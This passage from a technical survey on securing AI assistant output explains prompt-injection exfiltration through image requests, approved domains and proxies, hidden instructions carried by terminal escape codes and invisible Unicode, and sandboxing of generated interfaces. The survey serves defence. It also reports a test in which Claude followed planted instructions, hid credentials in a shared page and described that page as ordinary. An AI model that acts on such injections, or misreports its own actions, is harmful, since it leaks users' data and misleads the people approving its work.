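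### SearchLeak: the check came after the request

SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required an employee to click one link to Microsoft's own site. The link's address contained text for the search box, and Copilot treated this text as the employee's own instructions, although the attacker had written it.

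Microsoft had anticipated that a reply might contain dangerous HTML, so its software wrapped the reply in tags that make a browser display the contents as text. This would have prevented an image from loading, but the software added the tags only after Copilot had finished writing.

Like most chat applications, Copilot streams its replies, displaying the text while the model is still producing it so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. In SearchLeak, the image tag arrived partway through the reply, and the page inserted it as live HTML. The browser immediately requested the image. When Copilot finished, the software wrapped the reply, which turned the tag into harmless text, but the request had already gone out with the title of one of the employee's emails. Email titles can be valuable because some contain login codes.

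A security check on the finished reply is therefore too late if the browser has already acted on part of it. Varonis recommends sanitising the reply when it is displayed. In a streaming application, this means sanitising each partial version before the browser inserts it into the page. The computer then has to process a growing reply many times, and the appearance of the text may change as more arrives, for instance if a line that looks like live HTML turns out to belong to a code example. An application could also withhold the reply until it is complete, which is simpler but makes users wait.

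A CSP doesn't have this timing problem, because the browser checks it before each request, even if the reply is unfinished. Copilot's CSP worked as designed in SearchLeak too. It would have blocked requests to the researchers' own server, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a function that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address. When the browser contacted this function, Bing's server sent a request for that address to the researchers' server, and the request included the email title.

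Varonis says that Microsoft has fixed the chain, but doesn't describe the change. Varonis calls the flaw critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, partly because the user had to click. Requiring a click doesn't seem like much protection, since the link was a genuine Microsoft one and users following the usual advice about suspicious domains would have had no reason to avoid it.

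Asking for the user's permission can also fail if the browser requests an image before the user answers. In the workplace application Notion, an instruction planted in a résumé led the AI to add an external image to a page for tracking job applicants. Notion asked whether the user trusted the image's address. According to hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of research by the security company PromptArmor, the browser had already requested the image by then, so rejecting the change made no difference.

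A leak can also happen long after the conversation, in a different program. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that could send messages to its user's inbox without approval. The messages could contain external images, so data leaked when the user opened a message. To prevent this, Microsoft would have had to apply the same rules to the message display as to the chat, because the model's text was no more trustworthy in the inbox.

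### What an approved domain can do with a request

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the approved services forwarded data. A service that merely stores it can be just as useful to an attacker.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* gives an example from January 2026 involving Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. Superhuman's content security policy allowed requests to the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms uses the same domain and lets people submit a form by opening an address that contains the answers. The researchers planted an instruction in an email that made the assistant create an image whose address contained the user's emails as answers to a form. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the researchers' form. One reply could carry the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40.

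PromptArmor reported the flaw to Superhuman on a Friday night, and by the following Monday the company had disabled the vulnerable features. It deployed the first permanent fix a day later and finished further ones in January, some of which dealt with other routes by which data could leak. The assistant in Superhuman Mail could open any web address to answer a question, so a planted instruction could make it send data directly. Restricting what the browser displayed wouldn't prevent this, because the request didn't depend on the browser showing anything.

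The Google Forms route worked again a few months later in Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI. PromptArmor reported it in April 2026, and its *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* says OpenAI has since fixed it. The underlying problem was already public in 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard accepted images from any Google domain. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that anyone could use a Google scripting service to run a program on one of those domains and collect the data.

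An approved domain can also change hands. Salesforce still listed a domain in its policy after the company's registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received sales contacts from Salesforce's AI agent through an image. Salesforce corrected the list and, according to Willison, blocked the agent from creating links to untrusted addresses.

These cases suggest that a list of allowed domains gives poor protection when it is based on well-known companies. Microsoft owned Teams and Bing, but an outsider could still use both. For each domain on the list, the operator needs to know whether any service there can fetch another address, store what it receives or run a customer's program. Few people could answer that confidently for a domain with hundreds of services, and the answer may change when the owner launches a new product. A domain that holds only the application's own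 image files is much easier to assess.

### Disclosures since July 2026

On December 3, 2026, the former Aim Labs researchers, now at the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) describes them as zero-click attacks, like EchoLeak. The user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question while the attacker's email was in the inbox. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the user didn't have to approve any permissions.

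In one of the three, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server when the browser loaded the image, as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato reported its findings between July 29 and August 20, after Varonis had announced that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Evidently, Bing could still forward data in some cases after that fix. Microsoft closed the new Bing route on November 15. Bing was on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025, so attackers could have known for more than a year that it was worth examining.

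Even a perfect CSP for the chat page would not have stopped the other two attacks, because their requests didn't come from the user's browser. In one, Copilot put confidential data in a link inside an Office document or PDF, and Microsoft's background software sent the data out when it processed the file. Microsoft fixed this on November 11. The other attack sent data out from the environment where Copilot runs code, and Microsoft had fixed it in September.

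Cato knows of no customers who lost data through these flaws. Most of the evidence here comes from companies that sell security products and tested other companies' software. They showed that the leaks were possible in widely used products, but not how often thieves used them. A leak through an image request is easy to overlook, because the user sees at most a missing picture.

OpenAI fixed a related flaw on September 18, 2026. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that it affected previews of HTML pages in ChatGPT's desktop application, and credits the security company Check Point with finding it. Crafted content could send out chat data despite Lockdown Mode, a setting with extra restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*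 (2026). The preview ran in a sandbox, so the case is more about the strength of sandboxes than how replies are formatted.

### Comparing the remedies

The five usual remedies all limit what a reply can make the browser request. They differ in how much useful formatting they remove and in what an attacker can still do. The table assumes that the application also sanitises its HTML to block scripts.

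| Remedy | What can still send data out | What users or operators give up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | An address that the user copies and opens, or that another program previews | Bold type, tables, images and clickable links |
| No external images | Links that the user clicks | Photographs and charts from other sites |
| Approved domains | An approved service that stores or forwards data | Images from other domains, and time spent reviewing the list |
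| Proxy | The proxy itself, if it fetches any address it receives | The cost of running another service |
| Asking the user | Requests that the user approves, or that go out before the answer | Interruptions, and some judgement about web addresses |

Plain text gives the strongest protection in the browser because the page escapes the entire reply. It suits a short answer, such as an order's delivery date. It is a poor choice for a programming assistant, whose users need code set apart from explanation, or for a comparison of ten suppliers, which is hard to read without a table. Many applications can get most of the benefit of formatting by allowing bold type, lists, tables and code, none of which has to load anything from outside the page.

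Blocking external images removes the automatic request while keeping nearly all other formatting. The sanitiser in Google's Gemini assistant detects external image addresses and doesn't render them, so Google says an attack like EchoLeak's doesn't apply. This seems worthwhile for an office assistant that reads private email, since few answers about orders need a picture from another website and the application can still draw its own charts. A shopping assistant, though, would be much less useful without product photographs.

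Links can still leak data if the user clicks them. Checkmarx showed that a link in a Gemini reply could carry private data in its address. Google closed the report in October 2025 without a fix, saying that a fix was infeasible and that the flaw was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google does remove links that its Safe Browsing service recognises as malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on any list. Google's position is understandable, because links let readers check an assistant's sources, but it leaves protection dependent on readers not being persuaded to click.

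Microsoft also declined to treat Checkmarx's image attack on Copilot Chat as a vulnerability. It replied that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, didn't work reliably in different environments and came with warnings. Checkmarx thinks this response leaves users to manage the risk. Microsoft's objections concern how likely the attack is to succeed, but Microsoft gave no reason why a chat window should load an image from an unknown server.

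A list of approved domains allows some images and works even when a sanitiser misses a tag. GitLab's rule for Duo is quite strict, allowing only the company's own domain. Microsoft's list for Copilot was much longer and included services that outsiders could use. The main drawback of a short list is missing images, while a long list needs continual review. Even with a ban on external images, a CSP is useful because it would block an image that the renderer let through by mistake.

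A proxy is a server that fetches images on the browser's behalf. The browser then contacts only the operator's server, so the list of approved domains can be very short and outside sites don't learn the user's network address. But a proxy that fetches every address it receives sends the attacker the same data as a direct request would. Copilot's attackers in effect used Teams and Bing as proxies of this kind. PromptArmor recommended that Notion ensure its image delivery service could not redirect requests to arbitrary sites, which would bypass Notion's CSP.

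A proxy therefore has to decide which addresses to fetch, and where an address came from is a better guide than how it looks. Willison describes a rule of this kind in the tool that fetches web pages for Anthropic's Claude assistant, which accepts only exact addresses that the user typed or a search returned. This prevents Claude from adding private data to the end of an attacker's address and fetching the result.

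The rule originally had an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site offered links for successive letters, and Claude spelled out the information by choosing among them, without writing a new address. Anthropic has since removed the exception. An image proxy with a similar rule would need to refuse addresses from untrusted pages for the same reason, which would also block some legitimate pictures.

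Asking the user before loading an image preserves the most function, because any image can load after approval. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* recommends this, together with a strong Content Security Policy (CSP), for HuggingChat, a chat application for various AI models. In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a confidential financial document and asked about reviews on a website, and the model sent figures from the document to the researchers through an image one pixel wide. PromptArmor reported this to Hugging Face, the company behind HuggingChat, on December 1, 2025, and published it after receiving no response.

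PromptArmor advises showing the full address before the image loads. In the Superhuman case, the domain alone would have reassured many people because it belonged to Google, but the rest of the address contained their emails. Even a full address may not help when the data is encoded, as in the attack on GitLab Duo, because the user would see a long string of letters and digits like those in many legitimate image addresses.

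## Control codes and invisible characters in plain text

Showing a reply as plain text works well in a browser, where escaping stops the browser from treating any of the text as code. It is less safe in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands and read the results, because a terminal treats some characters as instructions. Many coding assistants run in terminals. Other characters are invisible in both browsers and terminals, so a reader can't tell they are there.

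### Letters and commands in one channel

Modern terminal programs imitate machines such as the VT100, a screen and keyboard from the 1970s. The computer sent such a machine both text and instructions for displaying it in a single stream, and terminals still work this way. To print a word in red, a program sends the escape character (number 27 in the standard table of characters), then `[31m`, then the word, and finally a code that restores the normal colour. An escape code makes the terminal treat characters as a command, which is the opposite of escaping them, despite the name.

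Other codes move the cursor, clear the screen, turn text into a link or, in some terminals, write to the clipboard. They have ordinary uses, such as redrawing a progress bar. But a terminal receives text with no record of who wrote it, so it also executes codes in a downloaded file or a model's reply.

MITRE's *CWE-150*, the catalogue entry for failing to neutralise control codes, traces the attack to at least 1994. On dgl.cx, David Leadbeater describes an audit of terminal programs in 2022 and 2023 that found ten vulnerabilities through which displayed text could lead to an attacker's code running. Leadbeater also shows that text can deceive without any escape code. Backspaces in one short script moved the cursor back over part of a line, so the script appeared on screen to print "good" but printed "evil" when run.

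A flaw in iTerm2, a terminal program for Macs, is a more serious example of plain text being unsafe to display. In versions up to 3.6.9, displaying a .txt file could run code (NIST, *CVE-2026-41253 Detail*, 2026). iTerm2 exchanges messages with a helper script on remote computers through ordinary terminal output, and it accepted these messages from any text it displayed, including a file (Nguyen, *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, 2026). The attack also needed a malicious file with a particular kind of name in the user's current folder. A fix was in iTerm2's code on March 31, a day after the flaw was reported, but it had not reached a stable release by April 17, when Nguyen published the flaw.

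### When a model writes the codes

On November 25, 2024, Leon Derczynski published a post on how language models can output escape codes. Within two weeks, Rehberger built on it in *Terminal DiLLMa*, an Embrace The Red post about a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the reply in a terminal. When the file or page contained planted instructions, the reply could make the terminal beep, flash and clear its screen.

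Those effects are mostly a nuisance, but Rehberger also got replies to write text to the user's clipboard. Most of the terminals tested removed the final line break when the user pasted the text, which kept a pasted command from running at once, but some did not. In the terminal inside Visual Studio Code, a reply could contain a link with private data in its address, although the editor asked for confirmation before opening it. In Apple's Terminal, one escape code triggered a lookup of an internet address without a click, and the lookup could carry data to an attacker, much as an image request does in a browser. Leadbeater had described that flaw in 2023.

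Models differ in how likely they are to write such codes, and few public measurements exist. An entry in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that Google's small model gemma-3n-E4B-it passed 39 of 58 tests that tried to elicit raw escape codes. MITRE suggests that developers could leave the codes out of a model's vocabulary of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. It rates this measure as having limited effectiveness, because a model might still assemble a code from several tokens. A filter between the model and the terminal can remove the codes however the model produces them.

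### Claude Code in April 2025 and since

In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal. The company's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reports that Claude Code did not filter escape codes from the descriptions or outputs of tools on MCP servers.

In the main test, a tool returned a description of the user's computers in which escape codes made one sentence white, hiding it on a white background. The user saw a harmless description, but the model read the whole text and later recommended downloading software from the server named in the hidden sentence. The escape codes only hid text from the user and did not damage the terminal.

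White text would be visible on a dark background, which many programmers prefer. But Trail of Bits also describes methods that don't depend on colour, such as moving the cursor so that later text covers the instruction, or clearing the screen.

Claude Code has changed a good deal since then. A release note from Anthropic lists a fix for control characters that reached the terminal from background agents. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes another fix, released on August 6, 2026, for tabs or invisible characters that hid part of a command from the approval dialog. Neither fix shows whether the 2025 cases still work or whether Anthropic has closed every route.

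A developer can fix one route and miss another, as GitHub, a code platform like GitLab, did with its command-line program, GitHub CLI. One of the program's commands displayed the logs of automated jobs without filtering them, and a stranger could influence a log by proposing a change to the code. OSV's *CVE-2026-45803* reports a fix in version 2.92.0, but that fix covered only the log command. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026) lists other commands with the same flaw, including some that print content from AI agents' tasks. GitHub fixed those in version 2.97.0.

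### Characters that nobody sees

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, from Latin letters to emoji. Some characters have no visible shape, such as the zero-width joiner, which tells software to combine the characters on either side of it. Another set, called *tag characters*, duplicates the ordinary letters and punctuation but normally displays as nothing. Someone can write a paragraph in tag characters, and a reader will see an empty space or no space at all. A model receives the characters' numbers rather than a picture of the page, so it may read the paragraph and follow any instructions in it.

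*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes a planned exercise in which the security team at Block, a payments company, attacked its own employees. The team hid instructions for goose, Block's open-source agent, in invisible characters. It first put them in calendar invitations, which produced no result in about five days, and then in a "recipe", a saved goose workflow that users can share. Some employees ran the recipe, but a typing error in the instructions stopped the attack. Finally, the team posed as a user reporting a bug and persuaded an employee to open the recipe, which ran a simulated data-stealing program on the employee's laptop. Block's monitoring staff detected and contained it.

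Because of the invisible characters, an employee who inspected the invitation or recipe would have found nothing suspicious, but the characters clearly didn't make the attack reliable. goose now displays a recipe's instructions when it loads them and strips zero-width characters. Displaying the instructions alone would not have been enough, because the invisible part would not have appeared.

### The gap between displayed and stored text

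Tag characters and white text on a white background both make the text a person sees differ from the text a program stores. This is most dangerous when a person has to approve an action, because the program acts on all the stored text, including the parts the person can't see.

OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) reports that, until March 2026, a tool's title could carry escape codes into the approval prompt and permission log of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An untrusted tool could therefore falsify what both showed. The fix sanitises titles at their source, before they reach the prompt or the log.

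Cleaning only the displayed copy can make matters worse. MITRE cites an application that removed escape codes from a file name in its permission dialog but kept them in the name it used, so a user could approve access to one file but grant access to another. An application can avoid this by rejecting such a name, cleaning it before both display and use, or displaying the codes as visible symbols.

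Length can also hide part of a command. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions that a user can approve afterwards. According to Anthropic (2026), since October 30, 2026 it has refused approval from that list if the user can't read the whole action. If the terminal window is too short to show it all, the user has to enlarge the window first.

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* shows that tag characters survive copying and pasting. It quotes Rehberger's account of how Riley Goodside discovered in January 2024 that a model can follow invisible instructions in pasted text. An employee who copies a paragraph from one assistant's reply into another assistant may therefore pass on instructions without seeing them.

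Escape codes saved in a log can take effect long after the original conversation, when someone opens the file in a terminal. A search for an ordinary word won't find the same word written in invisible tag characters, which have different code points, so an investigator could search the right log and miss the evidence.

### Stripping, showing, allowing and normalising

MITRE advises developers to neutralise or strip escape codes from a model's output before it reaches a terminal, for instance by allowing only printable characters and selected whitespace. It rates this measure's effectiveness as high. It added the advice in April 2026, after a suggestion from Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA.

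Replacing the escape character with a placeholder, as Trail of Bits recommends, does not block every control sequence in every terminal. Trail of Bits reasons that every sequence modern terminals recognise begins with that character, but Leadbeater's audit found that Kitty, WezTerm and some other terminals also accept single characters in place of the escape character and the bracket after it. AtomCode, an open-source coding agent, strips both the escape character and these single-character substitutes but keeps tabs, line breaks and carriage returns. A carriage return moves the cursor to the start of the line, so in many terminals later text can still overwrite earlier text.

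Stripping control codes removes colours, links and progress bars from the text, and it leaves the reader no sign of an attempted attack. Printing the codes visibly preserves that evidence. In caret notation, the escape character appears as `^[`, and the terminal does not act on it. Embrace The Red recommends visible printing as the default for model output. The visible codes clutter the text, which a programmer reviewing a command can tolerate more easily than someone reading a long explanation.

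Allowing a fixed set of codes is a compromise. When Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, displays messages from remote servers, it now allows colours, line breaks and tabs by default and masks all other control characters. Johannes Schindelin, who proposed the change, kept colours because existing server scripts use them for emphasis. But colours were enough to hide a sentence in Trail of Bits' test, so this default protects the terminal better than it protects a user who relies on seeing all the text.

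A program may need to add control codes of its own. Claude HUD, a plugin that displays Claude Code's activity, built terminal links from the names of folders and code branches without cleaning them. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-47090* reports that an attacker could use such a name to forge prompts or write to the clipboard. Filtering the finished line would have removed the plugin's links too, so the plugin needs to clean each name before putting it into a link, just as a web page escapes a value before inserting it.

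Some developers rely on *normalisation* to handle invisible Unicode. It converts different encodings of a character into one standard form, which helps when comparing text, but it isn't a filter for hidden text. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that even NFKC, one of the broader forms, leaves tag characters in place, so a program has to remove them explicitly. NFKC can also change meaning, for example by turning x² into x2, which is a serious error in a formula.

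### Emoji and right-to-left scripts

It would be simpler to delete every invisible character, but ordinary writing uses many of them.

| Character | Ordinary use | Result of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | Combines several emoji into one, such as a family | The family appears as separate people |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Keeps certain letters apart in Persian | The letters join and the word is misspelt |
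| Tag characters | Identify the flags of England, Scotland and Wales | All three become the same black flag |
| Direction marks | Keep numbers and Latin names in place in Arabic or Hebrew | Parts of the sentence may appear in the wrong order |

Direction marks are particularly awkward because readers of Arabic email need them to work, but they can also be used to deceive. Leadbeater mentions an attack called Trojan Source, which uses them to disguise program code, so code reviewers need to know when they are present.

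The right filter depends on what the text is for. LangChain's *sanitize control chars* describes a strict filter that removes deceptive invisible characters and direction marks, then replaces every remaining control or format character with a space. This breaks joined emoji and some Persian words. LangChain intends the filter for error messages, configuration files and tool output, where the damage will usually be minor. In an assistant that drafts letters in Persian, it would introduce spelling mistakes into nearly every reply.

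It is better to show every hidden character as a visible symbol in commands, file names and web addresses awaiting approval. A Persian file name will then contain an odd-looking symbol where the non-joiner is, but the user will be approving the name that the program uses.

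## Running generated code and interfaces in a sandbox

Some output is useful only if it runs. If the employee in the office example asks for a chart of late orders that can be sorted by supplier, the reply needs a script to redraw the chart when the employee sorts it. A sanitiser would remove the script, and escaping would show the employee the code instead of the chart. The application therefore has to run the code, even though a supplier's email may have influenced it.

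*Containment* means limiting what content can reach, without changing the content. Unlike cleaning, it doesn't require the application to recognise the dangerous parts of a text, which Copilot's link filter failed to do. A contained script can do anything inside its compartment, so safety depends on what the developer lets in and out.

### How a browser contains a page

Browsers keep websites apart by *origin*, the combination of protocol, domain name and port number. A script from one origin can't read the pages, cookies or storage of another. If the application put the chart's script directly into the chat page, the script would run with the chat page's origin and access rights, as in the DeepSeek case. The application therefore gives the chart a different origin, often on a domain reserved for such content.

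The chat page then displays the chart in a *frame*, an element that shows one web page inside another. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, lists the default restrictions on a frame with the `sandbox` attribute. The browser disables scripts and forms, stops links from opening in other windows or frames, and gives the content an opaque origin, which matches no other origin.

The developer can restore individual rights by adding keywords to the attribute. The sortable chart needs only the first one in this table.

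| Keyword | What the framed page may do |
|---|---|
| `allow-scripts` | Run scripts |
| `allow-forms` | Submit forms |
| `allow-same-origin` | Use its real origin, with that origin's cookies and storage |
| `allow-popups` | Open new windows |
| `allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox` | Open new windows that have no sandbox |
| `allow-top-navigation` | Replace the whole page in the tab, including the chat |
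| `allow-downloads` | Download files |

The chat and the chart can still exchange messages through a browser function called `postMessage`. The chat might send the order data, and the chart might send back the name of the supplier that the employee clicked. The chat's code handles each message from the chart, so it is a sink. It should accept only a few types of message and validate their contents.

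A sender normally specifies which origin may receive a message. *Sandboxes for HTML*, from the chat-interface toolkit assistant-ui, notes that a sender can't specify an opaque origin, so it has to allow any origin. The toolkit offers a frame that gives each page a unique real origin instead.

A frame on a separate origin can still contact other servers. To prevent this, the chat application gives the framed page its own Content Security Policy (CSP). Under the strictest policy, the page can use only what it already contains and what the application sends it.

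### Settings that undo the isolation

WHATWG warns against combining `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` when the framed page has the same origin as the outer page. A script in the frame can then reach the outer page, remove the `sandbox` attribute and reload itself without restrictions. This escape fails with either keyword alone, because the framed page either can't run scripts or can't reach the outer page.

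Using `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` together can be reasonable when the embedded content has a different origin from the page that embeds it. WHATWG gives the example of a map from another site, which needs both keywords to communicate with its own server. A reviewer therefore has to check where the content comes from as well as which keywords the sandbox uses.

A separate domain also protects users who open the framed page directly in a browser tab, where the frame's `sandbox` attribute has no effect. An attacker may persuade someone to do this, and if the page is on the application's own domain, its scripts then run with the application's rights. WHATWG therefore recommends a dedicated domain for potentially hostile files, even when the frame's restrictions are strict.

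The browser applies the sandbox restrictions when a frame loads a page, so tightening the frame's `sandbox` attribute afterwards doesn't affect the page already loaded. A nested frame can't regain a permission that the outer frame lacks.

The `allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox` keyword lets the framed page open a window without sandbox restrictions, and `allow-top-navigation` lets it replace the chat with an imitation. Both are risky, even though neither exposes the chat's data.

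### Interfaces supplied by connected tools

MCP Apps, an official MCP extension since January 2026, lets a connected tool display a form, dashboard or other interactive interface in the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) lists Claude, ChatGPT, goose and Visual Studio Code as supporting it. The server's developer writes the interface in advance, and the tool's results fill it with data. The application that displays it, called the host, has to treat both the interface and the data as potentially hostile.

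*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires a sandboxed frame. If the host is a web page, it must use two frames, one inside the other. The outer frame has a different origin from the host, passes messages between the host and the interface, and loads the interface into the inner frame with limits on network access. The outer frame has both keywords from WHATWG's warning, but its different origin prevents it from accessing the host page.

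The sandbox protects the host better than it protects one interface from another. Hosts typically use one origin per conversation unless a server requests a dedicated one. If two tools' interfaces share an origin, the browser's same-origin policy doesn't isolate them from each other.

By default, an interface can't connect to any outside server. The developer may declare the domains it needs, and the host must block the rest. This helps if an attacker plants something in an honest developer's interface. It does little against a dishonest developer, who can declare their own server, although Salomon and colleagues say hosts should warn users about outside access. Their example list of allowed sources for images, scripts and fonts includes every subdomain of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Such broad entries are hard to assess, as Copilot's list of image sources showed.

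Despite its network limits, the interface can use the message channel to request that the host call tools on the interface's own server, open links, download files or add text to the conversation. The host can log every message and require the user's approval, but the specification makes approval optional for most of these actions.

Two kinds of message cause re-entry by putting text into the model's input. One adds a message to the conversation in the user's name, and the specification tells hosts to preserve that role. The other supplies text for the model to read in later turns. The Model Context Protocol announcement presents this as a convenience that lets apps "quietly update the model's context for later". The message in the user's name seems more dangerous, because the model receives a stranger's words as the user's own, as happened with Copilot in SearchLeak. A cautious host would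 show the user the text and ask before adding it.

According to OpenAI's *MCP Apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT implements this standard and adds optional extensions. OpenAI originally offered the feature through its Apps SDK, a toolkit for developers. Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP* reports that OpenAI merged its app directory with the plugins for its Codex agent in July 2026. OpenAI's documentation now calls the combined product "plugins".

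According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a plugin's interface runs in an isolated frame with a strict CSP. It can't use the clipboard functions or open the browser's own dialog boxes, and it can contain further frames only if the developer lists their origins. An embedded page from a listed origin follows its own CSP, so the plugin's network limits don't apply inside it. For example, an embedded editor could contact several other companies. OpenAI tells developers to include such pages in their security reviews.

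The plugin's server is outside the sandbox and can send data wherever its hosting company allows. An interface that can call tools on that server can therefore get data out without network access of its own.

### Pages that Claude writes

With Anthropic's artifacts, the model writes the page, such as a dashboard or a small application. Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes Anthropic's engineers from 2024 on the sandbox, their biggest challenge. They used sandboxed frames, a strict CSP and process isolation, which means the browser runs the artifact in a separate process from the main Claude page.

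*Inside Claude Artifacts*, by the security company Pluto Security, reports that every artifact on the web has its own origin, so two artifacts can't read each other, and that the CSP lets an artifact contact only that origin. Pluto tested this with an artifact that tried to reach Pluto's server in five ways, including an image request. The browser blocked all five. None was a link that the viewer has to click, so the test is evidence only about automatic requests.

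Artifacts can also use connectors, which link Claude to services such as a calendar. The Claude page around the artifact makes each request with the viewer's account, after the viewer has enabled that connector for that artifact. The artifact never holds a login token. When a colleague without a calendar connector opened Pluto's test artifact, the artifact could not read its author's calendar. Anthropic also does not let users publicly share an artifact that uses connectors.

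Pluto found that Anthropic's server checks the form of a publishing request but not the page inside it. When Pluto replaced a page on its way to the server, the server published the replacement. In a prompt injection test, Claude followed planted instructions in 10 of 85 attempts. It put dummy credentials from a local file in a part of the page that never appears on screen, and published the page.

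A sandbox can't prevent that kind of leak, because the page didn't need to send the credentials anywhere. Anyone who later received a link to the page would get them. Artifacts start private, so a person has to share the page, but that person would have no reason to suspect it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user approves each new artifact after reading a description that Claude writes. In a run where Claude hid the credentials, it described the page as an ordinary status page.

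### Building from approved components

A *declarative interface* avoids running generated code. The model describes the interface as data, and the application draws it with components its developers have already built. Google's open format for this is A2UI. *Introducing A2UI* describes a catalogue of approved components the agent may choose from, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The agent sends a list of components and the values to show in them.

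For the late orders, the model might specify a table, three column names and a button to sort by supplier. It can't include a script because the format doesn't support scripts, and the application can't draw a component that isn't in the catalogue.

The Decoder's *Google's open standard lets AI agents build user interfaces on the fly* reports that Google's researchers argue that generated HTML in frames is risky and often looks out of place. The point about appearance is hard to dispute. The risk depends on how the frame is set up, and Pluto's results suggest that a careful developer can contain arbitrary scripts well. A declarative format still leaves fewer browser settings to get wrong.

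The developer still has to trust the components. Google Cloud lists an image component among A2UI's examples, and the application would have to check the addresses that component loads images from, just as it would for images in a formatted reply.

The designs compare as follows, assuming that a CSP blocks every address the developer hasn't approved.

| Design | What it can show | What the operator has to trust |
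|---|---|---|
| Frame without scripts | Any fixed layout | The browser's sandbox |
| Frame with scripts but no outside connections | Interactive charts, calculators and games | The sandbox, and the host's handling of messages |
| Frame with scripts and approved domains | Live maps and dashboards | The sandbox, the message handling and every approved domain |
| Approved components | Arrangements of what the developers have built | The code of each component |

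A fixed catalogue of components is probably enough for a bank or an office assistant that mostly needs forms and tables. It would frustrate users of a data exploration tool, who may want a kind of chart that nobody anticipated. A general-purpose chart component would help, but developers would then have to review another piece of complicated code.

### Code that runs on a server

Models also write scripts that run outside the browser, for example to calculate averages from a spreadsheet. Operators usually run such a script in a *container*, which gives a program its own view of the computer's files and processes. They can block network access so that the script can't send the spreadsheet anywhere, and make the input files read-only so that it can't alter them. The script can write its results to a temporary folder that the operator later deletes. Limits on time and memory stop an endless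 loop from occupying the machine.

For a chart, the script can save an image, which the chat displays without running any code in the browser. The user can't sort or zoom the chart, which may not matter in a report.

An ordinary container shares the core of the operating system, called the kernel, with other programs on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel may let a script escape. According to Willison's (2026) summary of Anthropic's account, the Claude website uses gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, and Cowork uses a full virtual machine with its own operating system. Anthropic also keeps login credentials out of the sandbox where it can, so that code running there can't leak them.

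Network exceptions are a weak point in a sandbox, as they are in a CSP. Anthropic overlooked a way to get data out of the sandbox through its own file service.

### A login form in a secure frame

A frame with every restriction described above can still display a convincing copy of the employee's company login page. The employee may type their password into it, even though the frame can't read the chat's cookies or replace the chat page.

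Whether the password can leave the sandbox depends on the system. Pluto concludes that a fake login page in an artifact cannot send out what it collects, because the browser blocks outside connections. An interface in MCP Apps can pass the password to its own server in a tool call. The host may log the call or ask for approval, but the message is valid and the sandbox allows it.

Declarative components don't solve this either. A remote agent could request a card with a text field labelled "Password" and a button, which are all ordinary components, and an application normally returns a completed form to the agent that requested it. The form would also match the rest of the application, which could make it more convincing than a frame with the wrong fonts. Google Cloud says that a remote agent can't "steal credentials through a UI widget" because the application draws only approved components,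 but that is true only of attacks that need hidden code.

The usual defence against phishing is to show users where the application ends and outside content begins. Salomon and colleagues list phishing as a threat to MCP Apps and advise hosts to mark the frame's boundary clearly. Yet their specification lets a server request an interface that has no visible border or fills the window. Model Context Protocol's *Design Guidelines* tell developers that an app should read as "a continuation of the chat". Hosts typically add a title bar with the app's name and the server it came from. The tool or its server supplies the name, so the host's own record of the source is more useful.

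Anthropic's instructions to Claude prohibit publishing forms that collect credentials under false pretences. Pluto Security found that such rules work well in practice, and better with more capable models, but the server doesn't enforce them. The test with hidden credentials doesn't show how often Claude would build a fake login page, because the rules didn't cover the kind of leak it tested.

Removing the need for password fields inside a conversation may be more effective. OpenAI recommends that plugins link accounts through OAuth, a standard in which the user signs in on the service's own page and the plugin receives a limited token. If a host handled every login this way, it could tell users never to type a password into an app's interface. An application with declarative components could go further and reject any password field an agent requests. That check is harder in a frame with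 scripts, which can redraw the page after the host has reviewed it, so users would still have to remember not to enter a password there.

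## Showing a result that the planning model never reads

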